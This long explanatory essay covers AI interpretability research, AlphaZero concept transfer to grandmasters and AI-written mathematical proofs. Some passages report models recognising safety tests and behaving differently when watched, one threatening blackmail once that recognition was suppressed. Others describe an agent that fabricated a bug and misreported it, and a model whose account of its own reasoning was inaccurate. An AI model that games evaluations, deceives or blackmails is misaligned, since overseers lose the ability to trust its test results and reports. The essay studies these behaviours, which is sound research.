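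The researchers tested the two paths by interfering with each separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate of the size stayed the same but the last digit changed, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. We would expect that answer if Haiku had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. So the graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but Ameisen and colleagues could not always predict the exact digit.

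When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph for that conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features as before. Haiku presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors. Nothing in training made the explanation match the method, so asking a model how it does something is not a reliable way to find out.

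The last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10, so this path does a kind of modular addition. Other researchers had found signs that language models place numbers on circles, as the small network that adds modulo 113 does. Ameisen and colleagues thought their features showed more and less precise versions of that method, but had not worked out exactly how the features and the circles fit together.

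The same addition features were also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a scientific paper's citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960, Haiku predicted the year 1995. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active because 36 + 1959 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a real function in the model, since its use in dating journal articles would be hard to guess from a set of sums.

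Addition is also an unusually easy case, because researchers can try all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. But Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled several features when they looked only at samples of text. For instance, they thought the feature for the endings 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5. They expected to make more such mistakes with vaguer subjects, such as refusing a request, which involves many features.

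### What the graphs left out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When it worked, an experienced person could often spot the main steps within ten minutes and understand the whole picture in one to two hours, though checking it by intervention could take longer. The researchers published selected successes, and even in these they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

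By the researchers' measure, the substitute failed to reproduce 21.7 per cent of the output of Haiku's neurons. That figure may understate the problem, because errors in early layers affect all the later ones. In a smaller test model, the substitute's error was about 11.5 per cent. But without the corrections for individual prompts, that substitute chose the same next token as the original model only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions.

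Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and Haiku refused. Almost all the active points on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. People trying to prevent misuse would especially want to understand such cases.

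Attention leaves a different gap in the explanation. When Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended and given three dates to choose from, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking B as the correct answer led to the reply, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on where the model directed its attention, and the method copies the attention proportions without explaining them.

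Lindsey and colleagues concluded that finding nothing dangerous with these tools would be only weak evidence that a model was safe, because the tools could easily miss a danger. This conclusion is reasonable and more modest than the striking examples might suggest.

### Reading intermediate steps in newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic published a less resource-intensive way of seeing intermediate steps, which it had tried on newer models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of rates of change.

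The calculation resembles the one used in training. For each layer, a program works out how much the numbers at the end of the model would change if the numbers in the residual stream at that layer changed slightly. It then averages these rates over many positions in 1,000 texts. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives each word a score as follows:

word scores = W × J × activity at the chosen layer

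Here J is the table of average rates for that layer, and W is the model's final step, which turns its last set of numbers into a score for every word or piece of a word it can produce. The highest-scoring words are those the activity makes the model ready to produce. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to the word "spider" in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, but a pattern that does so on average over a thousand texts is more likely to stand for spiders in general.

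Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing down any steps. In the lens, the result of the first step, 21, reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the model's layers, followed a little later by 42 and only in the last few layers by the answer, 49. In a separate experiment, they replaced internal values at different depths and found that the model used the steps in the same order.

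The researchers also tested whether a model depends on the words that the lens reveals. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

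The pattern for "spider" might already have contained a trace of the number 8, and swapping it would then have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the patterns for the answers and compared the results. Swapping the animals took effect in clearly earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

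One pattern can also serve several purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But when the researchers tried such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 worked, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps of small numbers failed especially often. Claude may handle these numbers in some other way, or its patterns for them may not match any single word.

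### Which tasks use these patterns

Most of what a language model does doesn't seem to depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model still had the information that the text was in Spanish, but it used that information in a different form to continue the text.

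The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and typically about 25 are meaningfully active at a time. When the researchers removed the strongest of them throughout a text, the model could still write fluently, classify the mood of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step dropped to almost zero. It also did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. The drop was smaller when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

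Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of patterns to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. The comparison is about what the patterns do, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, note that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Anthropic.

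The lens can also show that a model has recognised a test. One staged scenario tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail after reading emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never did. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the original test was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed of how it would behave in a real situation.

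### What is new since 2025

*J-Space* (2026), an article published a week later, asked what the new paper added, since researchers had already used the graphs of Haiku to find unspoken reasoning steps and rhymes chosen in advance. Researchers can now read such steps with little more than a multiplication once they have calculated one table per layer, instead of training a network with millions of features or spending an hour on every prompt. They also measured how often their interventions worked on whole sets of questions, where the earlier papers had mostly presented selected examples. They can now also explain why removing the same information from a model ruins its performance on one task but does not affect another, which they could not explain from the graphs.

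In other respects the lens explains less than the older method. It shows 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, but not how Opus 4.5 gets 21 from 4 and 17, whereas the older method could show how a model adds 36 and 59. The lens also lists words without showing how they are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whose legs they are. It finds little that people can read in the first third of the model, and even the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists from later in the model. A researcher who wants to trace the whole route from question to answer would need to combine the two methods, and would still lack a good account of attention.

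Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026) describes another method from Anthropic, introduced in May 2026, which turns a model's internal activity into a description in plain English. Training rewards descriptions from which the original activity can be reconstructed. Unlike the lens, these descriptions can express relations between things. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that such methods take much more computing to use and can make up details that are not in the activity. The descriptions can therefore be fluent but wrong, like Haiku's account of carrying the one.

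### Whether to aim for a full explanation

These methods all explain parts of what a model does, and researchers disagree about whether to hope for much more. Two months after the Haiku papers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that trying to explain AI systems through their smallest parts was a mistake from the start. They regard a modern model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists seldom explain behavior by adding up the contributions of nerve cells. People cannot fully explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it.

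Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, people could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual, often dangerous cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts responds to a similar view, that faithful explanations grow along with the systems they explain until they are too complicated to be useful.

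The argument from size is weaker than it seems. A paragraph can explain how a telephone directory works, even though it can't hold the directory's contents. Part of a language model's size presumably stores facts, such as state capitals, and the model may retrieve many of these in much the same way. An explanation of one answer can also be far shorter than an explanation of the whole model. But the point about unusual cases is a good one. The method worked on a simple question about Texas but failed on the scrambled request for password-stealing software, which is the kind of strange input that someone responsible for safety would care about.

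The comparison with the weather is less convincing. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because they are interchangeable, and their average motion gives the temperature and the wind. The parts of a computer are not interchangeable, and the average activity in regions of the 6502 chip revealed almost nothing about how it worked. If neural networks have a useful higher level of description, researchers have to discover it.

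Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and learning to strengthen or weaken these patterns, without first explaining the neurons. They say this approach has already made models more honest and more resistant to attack. The Jacobian lens works at a similar level, since it finds such patterns without identifying the neurons that produce them. On this point, the critics and the researchers at Anthropic now disagree less than the essay's title suggests.

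They also argue that the older approach has produced almost nothing useful. They mention a 2023 Google DeepMind project in which researchers spent months finding the parts of a large model involved in answering multiple-choice questions. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, their explanation worked less well. The essay does not discuss the Haiku graphs, which also took much effort but led to several correct predictions.

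### Google DeepMind's change of aim

By the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, one of the leading groups in the field, had partly accepted the critics' view. It turned away from ambitious reverse engineering and announced that it would look for partial understanding and test it on practical tasks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

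The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 working on them and got them to reproduce a model's activity more accurately, but found it hard to judge how much a smaller error mattered while some error remained. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier based on readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

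The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and gives Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Before releasing that model, Anthropic found that the model's rate of bad behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda used the same case in a talk on the change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). This simple method had worked better than more complicated ones.

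The team does not think others should give up on fuller explanations, but some people still objected to the change. One commenter on the announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable use might therefore miss the most important discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. That is probably true, but it does not explain how to make large advances.

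*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones that ignore a model's insides, they will keep the methods that win, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. For example, subtracting a pattern to reveal bad behaviour gave Anthropic a more informative test of Sonnet 4.5, but did not explain how the model recognises a test or why recognising one changes what it does.

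Still, partial accounts sometimes predict things that people would not otherwise have expected. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with patterns for words it might say, training it on what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. They then gave it records of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one, and asked for a short progress report, without any reflection.

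The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the lens, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the score rose to 0.22. In a second test, which used instructions to deceive users, suppressing these patterns undid only part of the improvement. The researchers had used an incomplete theory of how the model works to change it in a particular way, and had then found much of the cause of the change inside the model. They did not need to know what every neuron does, but they could not have predicted the scores.

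*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, treats the pragmatic and the ambitious programmes as two of six directions in the field. Others include studying how a model's internal workings develop during training, training models to explain themselves, and using AI to automate the research. The survey describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow. It also lists false confidence as a risk of the research, since a partial or wrong explanation may lead people to trust a model too much. Its first open problem is when people need to understand a model's mechanisms and when testing its behaviour is enough.

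## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Most researchers who look inside a network want to find out how it works, but a few want to learn something about its subject that people do not know yet. Chess suits the second aim because computers have beaten world champions since the 1990s, and because centuries of written chess knowledge make it easier to judge whether an idea is new. A group mostly at Google DeepMind extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

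### How AlphaZero learns chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search follows the more probable moves and replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It repeats this many times, spending more effort on lines that have turned out well so far.

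Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet bishop move 5 per cent. Looking a few moves ahead, the search finds that the capture loses a rook, so it explores other moves and comes to favour the bishop move. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the bishop move a higher probability in such positions and estimates a result closer to how the game ended. The improved network makes later searches better, and those searches provide better training examples.

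AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns only from games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined a version trained for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions.

### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

AlphaZero's network might have had nothing in common with human thinking about chess. To find out, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that takes the activity in one layer of the network and tries to calculate some fact about the position, such as how mobile the pieces are:

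probe's answer = w₁ × activity₁ + w₂ × activity₂ + … + constant

The researchers chose the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on to fit up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing AlphaZero's own weights. They then scored each probe on 30,000 other positions. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check, they scored 50 per cent accuracy as zero, since guessing would achieve that. They wrote 116 of the concepts themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into formulas.

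The researchers repeated the probing for every layer and for copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Many concepts were hard to read from the bare position or from a network with random weights, so the probes were not computing those concepts themselves. The scores rose quickly after about 32,000 training steps, mostly over the first ten of the network's twenty main layers. According to The Decoder, the network learned the values of the pieces first and much basic opening knowledge soon after, then spent hundreds of thousands of steps refining its openings.

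One probe had to reproduce Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activity. In the 12 positions where it most overestimated White's score, White could capture Black's queen. The network's activity apparently already reflected this capture, which Stockfish's formula did not take into account.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. Some human concepts, including Stockfish's formula for threats, became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero got stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent.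 Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test for, so they cannot show what the deeper layers represent instead.

### Searching for ideas that are missing from human games

The best-known example of a machine finding an idea that people lacked comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas systematically in chess. They released a first version of their study in October 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

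The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. So a disagreement was likely to involve something the network had learned late in training.

Like researchers who use sparse autoencoders, they assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activity in a layer. To score a position along a direction, they multiplied each activity by its number and added up the results, as in a probe.

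For each position, the search provided a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rejected. A program looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the preferred line had to score lower. Many directions can meet these conditions, so the program chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values. This makes most of the numbers zero and keeps out irrelevant information.

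Suppose a layer has only two units. Along the preferred line, their activities are 3 and 1 at the first step and 4 and 2 at the second. Along the rejected line, they are 1 and 1, then 2 and 3. The direction (1, 0) is enough to separate the lines because the first unit is more active along the preferred line at both steps. The second unit shows no consistent difference, so its component is zero.

A direction found this way may fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one, and used them as puzzles. Their pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that matched the finished one on fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's puzzles. They trained the pupil on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. After fifty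 passes through a small set of puzzles, the pupil reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and counted the independent patterns of activity each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games 7,857. A concept passed if, for every number of patterns they tried, the main patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced its direction more accurately than the same number from human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

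This measure of novelty is indirect, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play might also count as novel. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since nearly any new plan in chess resembles some older principle when described in words.

### How the grandmasters did

Been Kim, one of the researchers, drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", his term for what learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help. If AlphaZero's ideas lie just beyond human knowledge, the world's best players are the people most likely to have them in that zone. Grace Huckins described Kim's approach in *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, a November 2026 article for MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim now wants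 to transfer at least some of a network's knowledge to people, and in this experiment she used puzzles instead of verbal explanations.

The test had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase and never told the players what the concepts were or which one a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

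| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the improvement stated beside it, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.)

Altogether the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for any set of gains and losses that fits these counts. A gain of this size would still be fairly unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is considerably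 weaker than the published standard error suggests.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural choice that brings out a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that White has drawn Black's pawn forward to h6.

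In the line AlphaZero calculated, Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen lands on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to capture by a bishop. White takes the knight with a pawn, and takes the bishop after it captures the queen. White is better after this trade, even though players usually count a queen as worth nine pawns and a knight and bishop together as worth six. White has no immediate win and continues developing pieces, but the pawn on h6 has weakened the protection around Black's king, and White would be losing if that pawn were still on its original square.

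Players often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and sometimes they sacrifice a queen. People were surprised to see the two combined in a position where human principles recommend something else. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero moved the queen to d2, preparing to give up a pawn directly in front of White's own king to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and explained which squares it protected, but said the pawn advance "is not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people have stronger prior beliefs than AlphaZero, for instance about the value of the pieces. People also play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero's training rewards good play against itself.

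### What the players learned

All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group. For the pupil networks, training on random positions served as a comparison. A similar test with people would give some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves, rather than because they had grasped these concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think world champions are less susceptible to it than weaker players because they look for surprising moves all the time. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, and with only four per concept, one or two easy ones would make a difference.

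No one independently checked whether the players had understood an idea or only learned to recognise the kind of position in which it works. A test could show them pairs of nearly identical positions, where the queen sacrifice wins in one and loses in the other because the pawn never moved to h6. A player who had only learned to sacrifice the queen in positions of that kind would do badly.

In terms of the five kinds of understanding, the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions, and presumably at making similar plans. They could also say quite a lot about why a particular move was good. But nobody clearly stated what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The researchers tried, but their description, exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, would fit many chess games. They also calculated how the concept was related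 to named ideas, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. According to Newsroom America, Huckins's article likewise treats the players' comments as a sign of some explicit understanding that is hard to measure.

This is less of a failure than it may sound, because chess teachers have long used sets of puzzles on a theme, and strong players often find a good move before they can justify it. Still, the grandmasters learned about chess without learning, or needing to learn, anything about how AlphaZero's weights produce a move.

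Go offers evidence from many more people, since players have been able to study with freely available superhuman programs since 2017, but this evidence is also disputed. In 2023 Shin and colleagues concluded from the moves of professional players that human decisions had improved since such programs appeared. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who regularly trains with AI, thinks the same data show hardly any effect. But 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, quotes Lee Sedol as saying that Go has shown how quickly people's ability rises as they understand AI and learn from it. Lee knows the game as well as almost anyone, but this is his impression. Measurements of players' moves can mislead too, because players who memorise a program's opening moves will play more like the program whether or not they understand the moves.

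### Whether this could work in science

Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Kim's experiment was possible because AlphaZero could generate as many positions as the researchers wanted, the move it chose served as the answer, and an expert could try a puzzle in one sitting. Some skilled work is similar to chess in this way. Doctors already learn to read scans from many examples with known diagnoses, so a network that detected something new in scans might be used to teach them in a similar way.

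A chess player who finds stronger moves wins more games even without being able to explain them, but most of science needs explanations as well as better guesses. A physicist who could sense how an experiment would turn out but could not explain why would have trouble persuading colleagues and would probably be dissatisfied too.

According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Engineers, by contrast, could accept propeller charts they could not fully explain because their goal was to make propellers.

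Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI gives answers that people can't, or don't, understand. Nobody understood Thompson's evolved circuit at first, but two people later worked out most of it through patient study. When a new solution baffles physicists, it may be beyond their understanding, or it may only need the same sort of work.

Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow, Newsroom America reports. Mathematicians have already simplified some proofs that AI produced, but they had the steps of each proof to work from. Physicists may not have that advantage, because a network trained to predict a physical system may give only the prediction.

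## Proofs and programs written by AI

A proof or a program is a text, so people can study it without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. Mathematicians now understand quite well some of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, although nobody can say how the systems came up with them. Programs are often more worrying, because people can come to depend on a program that nobody has read.

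### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a short, clear proof, which other mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976, using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

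If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer checked that one could shrink the map at that spot, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needed five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

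Appel and Haken understood this strategy completely and could say what every part of their program did. But the computer checked a huge list of cases, and nobody could see a common reason why they all came out right. The mathematician Paul Halmos complained that he had learned very little from the proof and compared relying on the computer to consulting an oracle.

Later researchers dealt with the doubts about correctness better than with Halmos's complaint. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof-checking program had verified the whole argument, including the computer's part. Both versions are too long for a person to check by hand. Kempe's incorrect proof, by contrast, had given its readers plenty of insight, or at least the feeling of it.

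### What a formal check guarantees

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language so exact that a program can check it. Lean is the best-known program of this kind today. Its small core accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier steps, so it would reject a mistake like Kempe's.

Formal proofs used to take people years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude wrote one of that theorem in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms and leaving no gaps. Number theorists had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so Claude's work only made the result more certain. Mathematicians became certain of many of the new results of 2026 before they understood them. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the standard equations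 for fluid flow can "blow up", and a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with whole numbers from zero up, so a reader could misunderstand a theorem about differences. Checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof.

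On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

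If a proof has no formal version, somebody has to read it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically. Idrissi finds that the models' objections save time but does not take their agreement as enough to show that the argument is correct.

Formal checking weakens the link Flint drew between understanding and trust. A formal proof that Flint's sorting network always sorts correctly would be as good a guarantee as a program recovered from the network, even if nobody could follow the proof. But the proof would not help anyone change the network.

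### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the problem called 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition concerns three statements that may be true or false, such as "A or B or not C". With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred statements. Cleverer methods skip most of these, but for decades the time all of them needed still had this form:

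time = 2^(c × n)

Better methods had a smaller c. If c is 0.3, every ten extra statements multiply the time by eight. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that c cannot be reduced below some fixed positive number. Nobody could prove it, but theorists assumed it in proofs that many other problems are hard.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the bound for n statements and m conditions. Apart from constants, it is:

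time = (n + m)^constant × 2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) replaces c. Since it shrinks towards zero as n grows, no fixed c can be a lower limit. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still about 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculated that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions. Szeider also read the formal statement that OpenAI had checked in Lean, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. Szeider could confirm this without judging the proof itself.

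Anthropic had an independent refutation. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's entry in an online repository is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

People began working to understand the result almost at once. By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Bill Gasarch, recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its own proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis it refuted. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH*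 (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler refutation.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Another result from that October shows more clearly what people do with an AI's proof, because Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams described their part in detail. It concerns two problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The second, the shortest-paths problem, is to find the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map. The textbook method tries each town in turn as a stopover for every pair, which takes about n³ steps for n towns.

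Most theorists believed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. In November, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) published a two-year-old draft giving the reasons for this belief. Many people had tried and failed to lower the exponents, and lowering them would also make a family of related problems easier, but no deeper theorem supported the belief. Failed attempts are a kind of black-box test. They show that the methods people have tried do not work, but give little evidence about other methods.

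Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, breaking the quadratic and cubic barriers that were widely believed to hold. For a million numbers, though, n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent less than n², and this comparison leaves out enormous constant factors.

An internal Claude model found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead worked out a faster way to solve that problem, using 16 million tokens and no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September.

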